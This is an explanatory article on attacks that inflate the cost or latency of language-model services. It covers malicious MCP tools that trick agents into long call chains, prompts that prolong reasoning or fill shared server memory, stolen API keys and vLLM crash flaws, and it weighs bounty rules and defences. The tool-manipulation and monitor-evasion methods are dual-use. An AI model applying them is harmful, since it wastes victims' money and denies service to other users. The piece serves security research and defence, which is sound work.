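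The attack's subtlety makes it harder for the researcher to earn a bounty. A victim who gets a correct answer a minute late has hardly lost the service, so Google would probably question whether any service was denied. None of Microsoft's severity ratings for AI systems covers a correct answer that cost too much, and Anthropic's exclusions make payment unlikely. OpenAI's safety program may be the best place for the report, but a loss of 29 cents is not material harm. The researcher would need to show that the loss accumulates, for instance in a coding agent that reloads the same skill file every working day.

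### A tool that keeps asking for more

A decoy on a page usually affects one response, so the maximum response length limits the damage. But agents work in a loop of many steps, calling outside tools and reading the results. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on this loop through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools.

The attacker runs a tool server that the victim's agent uses, or replaces a legitimate one. The attacker keeps the tool's name and function and changes only its descriptions and status messages. These present the job as a procedure with several stages, each requiring another call with a long block of filler text. If the agent shortens the filler, the server requests it again. After the last stage, the server returns the result that a legitimate tool would have returned at once. An automated search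 refines the wording to lengthen the chain of calls without breaking the task.

If each response is limited to *M* tokens and the tool causes the agent to make *n* calls, the total can approach *n* × *M*. Zhou and colleagues set *M* to 16,384 and gave a comparison attack six calls to match their own budget, for a ceiling of about 98,000 tokens. They tested six models on 464 tasks from two collections, ToolBench and BFCL. The last column of the table counts only runs in which the long chain occurred and the agent completed the task.

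| Model and tasks | Output tokens, honest tool | Output tokens, malicious tool | Growth | Task success, honest tool | Attack and task both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315× | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3 32B, ToolBench | 638 | 65,273 | 102× | 94.6% | 80.5% |
| Seed 32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66× | 90.4% | 84.3% |
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658× | 83.8% | 78.2% |

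The model with the lowest baseline again had the largest multiple, and Mistral Large generated the fewest tokens of the four. Zhou and colleagues write that success stays close to normal, which is true for Llama but overstated for some of the other models, including one with a gap of 19 points. Part of that gap may come from runs in which the agent completed the task without being tricked into the long chain.

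At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, Llama's 81,830 tokens would cost $3.27 instead of about one cent. Input adds to the cost because the agent normally rereads the whole conversation at each step. With six equal calls and a final answer, it would reread about 286,000 tokens, adding another $2.29 before any discount for cached text.

The position of the attack accounts for more of the damage than the automated search does. A handwritten version of the malicious tool already produced between 33,000 and 71,000 tokens. An OverThink-style decoy, placed in the user's question because these tasks involve no retrieved pages, averaged at most about 13,000.

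The attack also slowed a separate, harmless workload on the same machine by 35% to 66% when 25 requests ran at a time on eight GPUs. A commercial provider would rarely have so many victims of one tool on the same server. All the tests ran in a simulator on tasks that need only one tool, so an agent with several tools might behave differently. *Clawdrain* (2026) extends this kind of attack to agents built on OpenClaw.

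Safety models that monitored the whole exchange flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, because nothing in the text looked dangerous or off-topic. Limits on tokens or tool calls reduced the cost, but the attack tended to use up whatever the limits allowed.

This attacker needs far more control than one who edits a web page. The victim must connect the agent to the attacker's server and give the agent a task that calls for the server's tool. A vendor could reasonably reply that the victim chose to trust the tool, and Microsoft's exclusion of flaws based on user configuration supports that reply. The argument is weaker if the vendor itself lists the tool in a catalogue, or if a trusted tool changes after installation.

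Here, unlike with OverThink, a researcher can point to a missing control, a limit on the whole task instead of on each response. This fits OpenAI's demand for discrete remediation steps. The loss of several dollars per task is also easier to call material.

### Public chatbots that pay by the token

Denial of wallet against a public chatbot requires the least control, because the attacker only has to type into the chat box. Suppose each 32,000-token response from the shop assistant in the first section costs the shop $1.28 and takes five minutes. One conversation running all day would cost $369, and thirty at once would cost about $11,000. If visitors don't need to log in, the shop has no user accounts on which to set a quota, and it may struggle to tell thirty customers from one script running thirty conversations.

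The attack can also take the assistant offline. A firm monthly budget with the model provider limits the developer's bill, but once the script has used up that budget, the assistant stops answering everyone. The provider's per-minute limit on the developer's usage can cause an outage sooner. Unless the product also limits individual visitors, the developer must choose between an open-ended bill and an outage.

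Whoever would have to fix the flaw is responsible for it. If the shop never set a maximum length for answers or a limit on requests per visitor, the fault is in the shop's product. The model provider did what its customer asked and charged for it, so a report to the provider would probably fail, whatever the provider's position on denial of service. Sapariya's finding was of this kind, since the analytics website, not the model's maker, showed no limit on the number of rows.

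The fault is in the provider's service if its software ignored a maximum that the shop had set, or if the provider kept charging beyond a limit it had promised to enforce. Every customer who relied on that control would then be exposed. The provider's bounty program is the right place to report this, and the researcher should describe the problem as a failed control rather than a long answer.

TechRadar's *USD15k bill destroyed a solo developer's startup* describes a developer who revoked a misused key within minutes of a billing alert. Google Cloud's billing figures lagged behind actual use, however, and the charges had already reached $15,400. The developer could have set tighter limits but had no control over the billing delay.

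A report sent to the right company may still not qualify. The company may have no bounty program, in which case the researcher has no permission to test its chatbot. If its program excludes denial of service, the researcher could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because the chatbot kept working and only the company's bill grew. That argument is reasonable under the usual meaning of denial of service, but a triager who counts denial of wallet as a form of it may disagree.

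### Stolen keys

Developers identify themselves to a model provider with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password for a paying account. Anyone who obtains the key can steal access to the account and run up charges for its owner. They need no special prompt, and the limits the developer built into a website don't apply because the requests go straight to the provider.

TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a three-person company in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month. On February 11 and 12, 2026, someone used its stolen API key to run up charges of $82,314.44, mostly on Google's Gemini 3 Pro text and image models. The figures come from one of the developers, who also said that Google had offered no adjustment.

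Google's design made some keys easy to take. Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that Google told developers for years to put keys for services such as Maps in the public code of their websites. If someone later switched on Gemini in the same Google Cloud project, the public key could also give access to Gemini, without warning to its owner. Leon's team at Truffle Security, a company that searches for leaked credentials, found 2,863 such keys on public web pages.

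The team reported this to Google on November 21, 2025. Four days later, Google said the behaviour was intended. It reclassified the report as a bug on December 2, after the team showed that some of Google's own websites were affected. In January it labelled the flaw a privilege escalation, meaning a key had gained permissions it should not have had. According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), Gemini began rejecting unrestricted keys on June 19, 2026.

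Google's label refers to access rather than money. A stolen key can expose uploaded files as well as run up a bill, and a report based on access to those files avoids the exclusions for denial of service. But if a developer leaves a key in public code against the provider's advice, the provider has no flaw to fix.

### A ChatGPT endpoint that multiplied requests

In January 2025, Benjamin Flesch, a security researcher in Germany, published details of a ChatGPT flaw that could place load on websites whose owners might have no connection with AI. ChatGPT had an endpoint, an address to which software sends requests, that accepted a list of web links. OpenAI's crawler, the program that fetches pages for ChatGPT, then visited each link. The flaw required no prompt and did not involve the model's output.

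SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT API vulnerability could enable large-scale DDoS attacks, security researcher warns* (2025) reports that OpenAI had not limited the number of links in a request. Gülen's *Can ChatGPT be used for DDoS attacks?* (2025) adds that the software didn't remove duplicates either. An attacker could therefore fill a request with links to one website. Claburn reported in The Register that one request could produce 20 to 5,000 or more requests per second to the victim's site, though these might not be enough to bring it down.

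The attacker had to upload the whole list in a single request, which weakens the amplification somewhat, since five thousand links of 30 characters each make 150 kilobytes. But each link caused a full page visit, and the visits came from the crawler's addresses instead of the attacker's. A website owner who blocked those addresses would also have blocked ChatGPT's legitimate visits.

In the advisory, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Flesch describes contacting OpenAI through Bugcrowd and by email and getting no reaction. BeyondMachines' *Flaw in ChatGPT API enables reflective DDoS attacks* (2025) also lists attempts through OpenAI's support and privacy channels and Microsoft's security forms, and records no meaningful response by January 10. Posting online as bflesch, Flesch complained that it is "always difficult to get attention for DOS/DDOS vulnerabilities".

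By January 21, a GitHub commenter had noted that the flaw no longer worked. Qrator Labs' *How ChatGPT accidentally became a DDoS weapon* reports that OpenAI disabled the endpoint in late January, after press coverage. The timing suggests that publicity mattered more than the bounty channel, but OpenAI gave no public explanation, and its engineers may already have been working on the problem.

OpenAI's rule against reports about model behaviour was not a reason to reject this report. The flaw was in ordinary web software, and the obvious fix was to limit the length of the list and remove duplicates. A researcher could also demonstrate the flaw harmlessly with a few links to their own website.

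Other programs' rules do not fit this case well. Google's category, as the press describes it, requires an effect on another account, and a website owner may not have an account. It also excludes volumetric attacks, although here a single request produces the flood. Anthropic and Microsoft would normally not pay for a report of this problem, though Microsoft might fix it because the attacker needs few resources. OpenAI's later safety program asks for a direct path to user harm, which would exclude harm to website owners if OpenAI reads the phrase literally.

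### A quota that comes back

Whether hidden text can drain a victim's quota depends on the quota's size. If an allowance is worth $20 at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, an OverThink-sized loss of 29 cents per page would use it up after about 70 poisoned pages. The malicious tool would use it up in about six tasks if only output counts, or four if the text the agent rereads also counts. A single web page is therefore unlikely to lock anyone out, but an agent with a malicious tool could use up its allowance in a morning.

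Suppose an attack uses up a victim's allowance in a Google product, and the allowance returns five hours later. Press accounts of Google's program don't specify how long a denial of service must last to count as persistent. SecurityWeek's list of accepted attacks gives some indication, because it also applies the word "persistent" to manipulation of a victim's AI environment and injection of HTML code into Google's sites. In both, the attacker leaves something behind that continues to cause harm until somebody removes it.

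On that reading, one drained allowance probably doesn't qualify, because the attack's effects end when the service returns. Five hours without an assistant may be a serious loss to someone at work, but that is more a matter of severity than persistence. A monthly allowance is a closer call, since the eventual reset is little practical help to a victim who loses the allowance on the second day.

The case is much stronger if the hidden text stays where the assistant will read it again. An email assistant might summarise the whole inbox each morning, including a message with a hidden task large enough to use up the victim's allowance. That single email would use up the allowance each time it renewed, until the victim found and deleted the message. A researcher can test this with two accounts of their own by waiting for the allowance to renew and recording whether the old message uses it up again.

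## One user's requests slowing or stopping service for others

A long response on a shared server could delay everyone whose requests run on the same machine, even though the attacker never accesses their accounts or data. A hidden task in an email, by contrast, drains only the accounts of people whose assistants read it. Whether a long response delays other users depends largely on the serving software, which runs the model and divides the machine among its users.

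### Slots and shared memory

A GPU spends most of each step reading from memory. It can read the model once to compute the next token of many answers, so serving software runs users' requests together in a batch. In older systems, a batch lasted until its longest answer ended, so a user who wanted one sentence might have to wait for another user's long answer.

vLLM, an open-source serving program, avoids this with continuous batching. Whenever an answer ends, a waiting request takes its place at the next step, while the longer answers carry on beside it. Two things can still run out. The server generates only a limited number of answers at a time, and each one holds a slot until it ends. Each answer also keeps its KV cache in GPU memory, in a pool that all users share.

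*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that when that pool is full, the server either makes new requests wait or preempts running ones, interrupting them to free their memory. To resume a preempted request, the server must copy its cache back from slower memory or compute it again, which adds work when the server has the least capacity to spare.

### A worked example with Little's law

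Little's law gives the average number of requests in progress on a system in a steady state:

requests in progress = arrival rate × average duration

Suppose a server has 100 slots and generates 50 tokens per second for each answer. A 500-token answer then takes 10 seconds and a 32,000-token answer takes 640. One account sends ten requests a minute:

short answers: (10 / 60) × 10 ≈ 1.7 slots

long answers: (10 / 60) × 640 ≈ 107 slots

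A limit of ten requests a minute would allow both, but the long answers need more than the server's 100 slots. The attacker's hundredth request arrives just under ten minutes after the first, before any of the answers has finished, so it takes the last slot and new requests have to wait. If other users already occupy 30 slots on average, the attacker needs to fill only the remaining 70, which takes about 6.6 long requests a minute.

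The example assumes that every answer reaches 32,000 tokens; if the average were half that, the attacker would hold about 53 slots. It also assumes a constant speed, but a real server slows down as the caches grow, so answers take longer and occupy more slots. Finally, the example covers only one server, and a provider that spread the same requests evenly over 1,000 such servers would lose about 0.1% of its slots.

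Memory would probably run out before the slots do. In the Code Llama example from the first section, each token uses half a megabyte of cache. A server with 80 gigabytes free for caches could hold 160,000 tokens, and the long requests would fill that in a little over three minutes, when only 33 of them would be running. Many newer models store less per token, so the memory would take longer to fill.

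A per-account concurrency cap limits how many requests one account can have in progress. With a cap of five, the attacker holds at most five slots however long the answers are, and finishes about one request every two minutes instead of ten a minute. The user with short answers needs 1.7 slots on average and would rarely notice the cap. The attacker would need 20 accounts to fill the server. Wang and colleagues say of their own attack that caps on individual accounts only slow down someone who spreads requests over many identities.

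The attack is also expensive for anyone who pays by the token. Keeping one server full takes ten 32,000-token answers a minute, which would cost $12.80 at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, or $768 an hour. At that rate, a subscriber on the hypothetical 200-message plan from earlier would run out of messages after 20 minutes.

### When long answers delay nobody

Wang and colleagues tested whether existing attacks hurt other users before designing their own. They ran Qwen3-8B in vLLM on a single GPU, with batches of 16 requests. Between half and three quarters of the requests came from LoopLLM, an attack that traps a model in repetition. Other users waited only 3 to 5.7% longer for their first token and about 7% longer for each token after that.

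The team also derived a limit on the delay. As long as the server has spare slots and memory, the extra wait for another user's first token does not depend on the length of the attacker's answer. In the Little's law example, the attacker breaks that condition by needing 107 slots when the server has 100. Until slots or memory run out, a 32,000-token response mostly affects the sender, which supports the bounty programs that refuse to pay for reports of it.

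The team then built an attack, Fill and Squeeze, that fills the shared cache and keeps it near capacity, so that the server repeatedly preempts and restores requests. By default, vLLM admits requests strictly in order of arrival. If the first request in the queue is too large for the remaining memory, the smaller ones behind it wait too. The attacker cannot see how full the memory is, but can estimate it from how fast their own answers are generated, because every step slows down as the shared cache grows.

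The table gives other users' average wait for a first token, in seconds, on one GPU running vLLM 0.11.2. ExtendAttack is an existing attack that prolongs a model's reasoning.

| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 3.46 | 1.07 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 | 13.29 |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain-text prompts | 11.05 | 97.83 | 5.31 |
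| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack | 35.95 | 104.50 | 16.08 |

Older attacks can also delay other users if they happen to fill the memory, though Wang and colleagues call them largely ineffective. Engorgio's 4,613 requests delayed nobody on Qwen, but ExtendAttack alone raised the wait on the DeepSeek model to more than 13 seconds, over twice as long as Fill and Squeeze did with plain-text prompts. The server preempted requests 773 times in that ExtendAttack run, compared with none under Engorgio. Fill and Squeeze usually delays other users more reliably and for less money, at $0.42 to $0.95 a run under the team's assumed prices.

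Those prices are for an outage on one GPU. The easiest target is a small server near its capacity. When the team held the attack's strength constant and spread the model over more GPUs, the delays fell sharply between two and four GPUs, and at eight the attack no longer worked. In a test based on real usage records, the attack cost 40% less during busy periods because other users had already filled part of the memory.

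### ThinkTrap

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) reports an attack that caused a full outage at a request rate that many services allow. The attacker needs no access to the target model's internals and measures only the length of each response.

Each prompt is 20 tokens long, which allows far too many combinations to try them all, so the attack searches over a list of 20 numbers instead. A fixed random formula expands those numbers into positions in the space where language models represent tokens, and the nearest real token to each position goes into the prompt. The target's space is hidden, so the team used one from an open model. An evolutionary algorithm then shifts the numbers towards those that produced the longest responses, and the process repeats.

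The team tested eight models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. They were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Magistral, Lumimaid, Llama 3.2, an OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-o4, DeepSeek-R1, and two relatives of DeepSeek-R1. Responses were limited to 4,096 tokens. For four of the models, the search used only 10,000 tokens to find a prompt whose response reached this limit. The others took up to 100,000. The search cost about two cents for DeepSeek-R1 and 44 cents for GPT-o4. ThinkTrap produced longer responses than the four comparison methods on seven models. On Llama 3.2, sponge examples did better when the search budget was very small.

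These numbers are less dramatic than they look. A budget of 10,000 tokens covers only two full-length responses, so effective prompts can't have been very hard to find on those four models. A 4,096-token response is also short for a reasoning model. Responses to the competition mathematics problems in the ReasoningBomb tests averaged almost 12,000 tokens. The prompts also transferred poorly. Those optimised for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output often worked on other models with the same training, but mostly drew fewer than 800 tokens from other versions of Llama and from unrelated models.

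To produce the outage, Li and colleagues ran an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on their own server, which had four RTX 2080 Ti consumer graphics cards from 2018. They sent 100 prepared prompts at ten a minute and capped responses at 32,768 tokens. Each prompt kept the server busy for about four minutes, and the delay before the first token rose steadily until about the 40th prompt. This matches Little's law, since ten requests a minute lasting four minutes each give 40 in progress. The rise then slowed as some early responses finished, but the overloaded server took longer to generate each token, so requests kept accumulating.

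Memory use on the busiest card grew from under 4 gigabytes to 8. After the 80th prompt, the server ran out of memory, and many requests failed or timed out. The server then answered some requests very slowly until it crashed again. The paper's main figures are a hundredfold increase in response time and a drop in throughput to 1% of normal.

It isn't clear which machine produced those figures. In the introduction, the team attributes them to a server with 16 Huawei Ascend processors at five requests a minute. But the evaluation describes the four graphics cards and ten requests a minute, and a separate test of defences used eight Ascend processors.

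The results with shorter caps suggest that the four-card server was very weak. A cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, the server still slowed down badly at 256, and only a cap of 128 kept it stable. The team concludes that output limits are a poor defence, but ten 256-token answers a minute come to just 43 tokens per second, less than the worked example assumes for a single user. A few people asking for a paragraph each would have caused the same slowdown without any attack. Part of the weakness may be because the server ran on Transformers, a general-purpose library for running models, instead of dedicated serving software like vLLM.

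The test of defences provides better evidence. It used a 70-billion-parameter model on data-centre hardware, with serving software that handled requests in order of arrival. Even with a filter to stop repetitive answers, the service collapsed after dozens of prompts sent at ten a minute. A scheduler that made long answers take turns prevented the collapse.

### What a private outage implies for large providers

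The *ThinkTrap* attack did not slow Gemini or ChatGPT, though a quick reader of the abstract could think it did, because commercial services and the fall in throughput appear in neighbouring sentences. Li and colleagues write in their ethics statement that they ran all stress tests on private and university servers with the administrators' permission. They sent commercial models only limited trial queries, within normal use, in June and July 2025, and contacted all the providers that October. The commercial tests therefore show that the prompts produce long responses, and the private tests show that enough long responses can exhaust a server. Nobody has published a test that shows both on the same commercial service, and such a test would be hard to run ethically.

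An account that sent ten requests a minute and received 32,768 tokens for each would generate about 3.3 billion tokens in a week. According to the paper, customers used 88.8 billion tokens of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12.4 million of Lumimaid in one week of June 2025. Such an attack would have added about 4% to the Gemini figure, which probably covers only traffic through OpenRouter and so a small part of Google's total. It would have generated 266 times the Lumimaid figure. At the prices in the paper, the week would cost the attacker about $33,000 on Gemini and $10,000 on Lumimaid.

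Ten requests a minute could plausibly stop a service run by a small host, or by a company or university that runs a model on one or two machines. Stopping a large provider's service would take thousands of accounts, though there may be exceptions, since a large provider could run a rarely used model on only a few machines. A researcher who suspects this would need evidence about that particular model, because an outage on a private server reveals little about how Google or OpenAI divides its servers among models.

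### Requests that crash the server

An attacker needs far less if a flaw in the serving software lets one request stop the whole server. vLLM has had many such flaws. vuln.today's *Vllm*, a page that collects vulnerability records, listed 113 CVEs for the program by late October 2026, a large share of them for denial of service. In three examples from 2025 and 2026, the denial of service had little to do with the length of the answer.

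The first flaw involves no prompt. Every web request has headers, lines of information that come before the content. vLLM set no limit on their size, so one request with an enormous header could use up the server's memory. GitLab's *CVE-2025-48956* gives the flaw a CVSS score of 7.5. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-48956*, the company, which sells products containing vLLM, raised its own rating from Moderate to Important because an attacker doesn't need to log in. Red Hat advised operators who could not yet upgrade to put a server that rejects oversized headers in front of vLLM.

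The second flaw involves *n*, a setting that lets a customer request several alternative answers to the same prompt. According to OSV's *GHSA-3mwp-wvh9-7528*, an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, vLLM checked that *n* was at least one but set no maximum. The server copied the request once for each answer before any copy reached the scheduler. When *n* was huge, the server was so busy copying that it stopped responding to everyone else, and its memory use grew by gigabytes per second until the operating system shut the program down. More GPUs would not have helped, because the request never reached a GPU.

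vLLM had made a similar mistake before. GitLab's *CVE-2024-8939* (2024) describes an outage through *best_of*, a setting that generates several answers and returns the best one.

The third flaw does come from the text of a prompt. Models that accept images or video use special markers to show where each belongs in the text. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) explains that if a prompt contained such markers without the matching image or video, vLLM looked for data in an empty list. Even a short prompt could cause this error and end the process running the model without producing an answer.

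| Flaw | Missing check | CVSS score | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-48956 | Size of the request's headers | 7.5 | 0.1.0 to before 0.10.1.1 | 0.10.1.1 |
| CVE-2026-34756 | Maximum number of alternative answers | 6.5 | 0.1.0 to before 0.19.0 | 0.19.0 |
| CVE-2026-44222 | Whether a marked image or video exists | 6.5 | 0.6.1 to before 0.20.0 | 0.20.0 |

The score for the second flaw is debatable. OSV's *CVE-2026-34756* (2026) describes the attacker as unauthenticated, but the score of 6.5 is for an attacker with a basic account. If no account were needed, the flaw would score 7.5, like the header flaw. Whether an attacker needs one in practice depends on how the operator sets up the server. vLLM's *Security*, the project's guide for operators, explains that a login key is optional and protects only some of the server's addresses. Anyone who can reach certain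 unprotected addresses can run the model, pause it or cancel other people's requests, so the project tells operators to block those addresses with a proxy.

### Why a crash gets a CVE number

A CVE record lists, for the people who run a piece of software, which versions have a flaw and which version removes it. All three flaws suit a CVE record because each has a specific missing check and a release that adds it, and thousands of operators may need to upgrade. A prompt that draws 32,000 tokens from a model whose operator allows 32,000 involves no missing check. An operator who thinks that answer uses too much compute can lower the limit without waiting for a new release.

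Since the fix for *n*, vLLM rejects values above 16,384 by default and suggests that public services set a much lower maximum, such as 64 or 128. A request for 16,384 answers of 500 tokens each would still occupy the 100-slot server from the worked example for 27 minutes, if the server did nothing else. The software would be working as designed, and the fault would lie with the operator for keeping such a high default on a public service. For a customer waiting in the queue, a half-hour delay may be worse than a crash and a quick restart.

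A crash caused by legitimate requests can still be a vulnerability. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, describes such a flaw in vLLM's speculative decoding, a technique in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them. Certain combinations of requests, each of which passed every check, could produce an invalid token and crash the process that all users shared. The crash ended everyone's requests, and the service stayed down until somebody restarted it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* rates the flaw Important, and vLLM fixed it in version 0.24.0.

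A flaw that causes excessive work can also receive a CVE number without a crash, if the software does the work before applying its own limits. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-71486* (2026) describes a vLLM function that turns token numbers supplied by a customer back into text. The function processed the whole input before checking the maximum lengths, so a customer with a valid login could consume excessive processor time and memory. This resembles getting around a quota rather than using it, because the software didn't enforce the operator's limit in time.

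Fill and Squeeze falls between these cases. It relies on vLLM's default settings, which admit requests in order of arrival and give no user a fixed share of memory. The lack of a fixed share could be considered a missing check, like the one on *n*. But the project could reasonably treat the attack as a reason to configure servers better, because a strict share would also slow down legitimate customers with long documents and, under vLLM's guide, rate limiting is the job of the operator's proxy.

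A CVE number alone doesn't prove that the developers agree there is a flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-9540* (2026) records a denial of service in vLLM 0.19.0 with a score of 5.5, attributes it to "some unknown processing", and notes that a proposed fix was still awaiting acceptance. A researcher who cites a CVE as a precedent should check whether the project released a fix for it.

### Bounties for machine learning software

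Until the summer of 2026, a researcher could report a vLLM crash to Huntr, a platform that paid for flaws in open-source AI software. As of September 2025, Huntr's *Participation Guidelines* required researchers to demonstrate a flaw on their own installation, never on somebody else's service. This solves the testing problem that makes denial of service awkward elsewhere, because researchers can crash their own copy without hurting anyone, and everyone who runs the same version in the same way has the same flaw.

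Huntr's guidelines were less favorable to reports about cost. Huntr would probably have marked a missing rate limit as informational, along with pricing plan bypasses that had no security implications. It asked researchers to consider whether anyone was likely to exploit the flaw and whether it affected a significant share of the project's users. A report of a prompt that only made vLLM generate text for ten minutes would have had little chance of being accepted.

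Huntr's *vllm-project / vllm* listing includes two reports from late March 2026 about the same outage, which an attacker could cause without logging in, through a function that adds and removes capacity. Both were closed as duplicates, and the listing doesn't show whether an earlier report was paid. vLLM's guide now lists that function among those operators must block, so a new report about it would probably count as a known configuration issue.

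Huntr stopped accepting reports about open-source software on June 30, 2026, and froze the program on July 31. Reports still pending then will not earn a bounty. The platform, which Palo Alto Networks bought in July 2025, now runs competitions where researchers attack AI agents in environments it controls. Huntr said a major reason for the change was the burden on volunteer maintainers, who had to assess the reports. Its program for flaws in model files remains open, but a flaw that lets a request crash a running server is a different kind.

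The obvious alternatives have also closed, at least for now. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) reports that HackerOne stopped taking submissions to a shared bounty for open-source software in the spring, because AI tools were finding flaws faster than maintainers could handle them. Google has suspended its open-source program, which covered Google's own projects and never vLLM, until 2027. vLLM takes private reports through a form. Its *Security Policy* classes denial of service as a vulnerability, normally of moderate severity, but doesn't mention a reward. A researcher who finds a crash in vLLM today can expect a CVE number and public credit but probably no money.

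Flaws in Google's own AI software are an exception. Google sends reports about open-source projects closely linked to its cloud or AI products to the programs for those products (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). A crash in a server behind a Google AI product would also fit the cross-user denial-of-service category much better than a long answer does. One request causes the crash, other people lose the service, and, on a strict reading of "persistent", the outage lasts until somebody restarts the server. If the server restarts itself within seconds, the outage is hard to count as persistent unless the attacker can crash the server again.

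## Limits on tokens, spending and time

Apart from the vLLM crashes, most of the attacks described so far depend on how much work an operator lets one request, account or task cause. An operator can limit each of these, but every limit also hinders some customers with legitimate long tasks. A cap on answer length would not have prevented the vLLM crashes, because those requests never got as far as producing a long answer.

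### Checks on incoming text

The first control is to check the prompt before the model processes it, most simply by rejecting long prompts. This would stop a 5,000-token AutoDoS prompt but not a 60-token puzzle, and it would also block requests to summarize long documents.

More sophisticated checks also miss attacks. *PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight existing defences against three attacks: AutoDoS, an attack that uses optimised gibberish, and one that plants a weakness in a model's training data. None worked against all three attacks on every model. A perplexity filter failed against AutoDoS because its prompts are fluent, and asking a model to judge the prompt failed against the poisoned models. In Liu and colleagues' ReasoningBomb tests, input checks alone flagged only 0.2% of the puzzles.

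An agent also reads text that arrives after the prompt, such as web pages. *OTora* (2026) tests a filter that scores each piece of fetched content for relevance and discards anything below a threshold. The test used a shopping agent and 50 tasks.

| Threshold | Attack success | Reasoning under attack | Delay | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 87% | 9.7× | 325 s | 95% |
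| 0.5 | 68% | 7.8× | 255 s | 81% |
| 0.7 | 48% | 6.3× | 205 s | 64% |
| 0.9 | 22% | 4.1× | 135 s | 41% |

The strictest setting cut attack success by 65 percentage points and accuracy on ordinary requests by 54. That is a poor trade, since customers would lose accuracy every day to guard against rare attacks.

### Requests and tokens per minute

The next control limits how much an account can use. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes default limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. In the lowest standard tier, a customer can send Claude Fable 5.2 up to 4,000 requests and receive up to 100,000 output tokens a minute. The request limit alone would hardly affect someone who wants long answers, since it would allow 4,000 answers of 32,000 tokens each, or 128 million tokens a minute. The output limit allows about three such answers a minute. Anthropic sets no separate cap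 on simultaneous requests, but the output limit has a similar effect.

Rate limits slow losses but don't cap the total. At $40 per million output tokens, an account running at a limit of 100,000 output tokens per minute spends $4 a minute, or $240 an hour.

These limits also don't separate a developer's users from each other. OpenAI sets its limits for organisations and projects, not individual users. It advises developers to set a limit for each user, with a hard cap or manual review for anyone who exceeds it.

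Anthropic counts the output tokens that the model generates, while OpenAI counts either the maximum output the developer has set or an estimate based on the length of the request, whichever is larger. Read literally, OpenAI's rule means that a short prompt with no maximum counts for very little, even if it leads to long reasoning. The rule also penalises a developer who sets a generous maximum for the occasional long answer.

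Legitimate customers are most likely to notice the limits when their traffic grows suddenly. Both companies restrict how fast usage can rise, so requests can fail even when an account is below its per-minute limits. Once traffic reaches a million input tokens a minute, OpenAI recommends increasing it by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. A company may have to spread out a large nightly job instead of starting it all at once.

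### Caps on answers and reasoning

A maximum output length limits the worst case for a single request. In OpenAI's API, this setting is optional and covers both reasoning and visible output. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first, which would cost $1 on GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Task budgets* recommends a maximum of at least 64,000 tokens at the two highest effort settings, or $2.56 on Claude Fable 5.2. Following this advice allows a response that costs 20 to 50 times as much as the five-cent request in the first section. A lower cap reduces the loss but cuts off more legitimate work.

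Limits that apply only to reasoning are mostly soft. Some older Claude models accept a budget for reasoning tokens, which Anthropic's *Extended thinking* calls "a target rather than a strict cap". Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reject requests that include one, according to Anthropic. Developers can instead choose an effort level, which Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes as soft guidance. The default is high, and the top level does not limit the depth of reasoning. Lower effort makes runaway reasoning less likely but can also worsen answers to hard questions.

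### Monitors that interrupt the model

An operator could, in principle, stop only the reasoning that has gone wrong and let long but useful answers finish. Li and colleagues tested a repetition filter, but it failed against ThinkTrap because the responses repeated ideas more than exact words. The filter also lowered the server's output from the start because it had to inspect every response.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a second language model as the monitor in *Beyond Content Safety*. The monitor reads each reasoning step as the first model writes it, and sends a stop signal if it finds an error, such as a loop or a drift away from the question. The team tested it against two attacks, OverThink and Deadlock, using 100 common-sense questions and two small reasoning models. Deadlock traps a model in endless reasoning. The table gives reasoning tokens as a multiple of the normal amount.

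| Model | Attack | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | OverThink | 3.39× | 0.67× |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Deadlock | 33.86× | 0.11× |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | OverThink | 29.74× | 0.26× |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | Deadlock | 16.85× | 4.69× |

A figure below 1 means that, on average, the monitor stopped the model before it had done a normal amount of reasoning. This saves money, but the user probably gets no answer. Victims of OverThink usually receive a correct answer that cost too much, so the monitor may leave them with no answer instead, which might suit an attacker who wants to deny service.

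The monitor wrongly flagged two of 193 correct reasoning chains (1.04%). However, the team used Gemini 3 Flash as the monitor in that test and GPT-4o in the test where the monitor stopped the attacks. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o located errors with 69% accuracy, against 87% for Gemini 3 Flash, so its false-positive rate may be different.

It is also unclear whether this approach would catch ReasoningBomb, because its puzzles keep the model working on a real problem and there may be no loop or drift to find. The simpler output check that Liu and colleagues tried flagged only 1.3% of the responses.

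### Deadlines and retries

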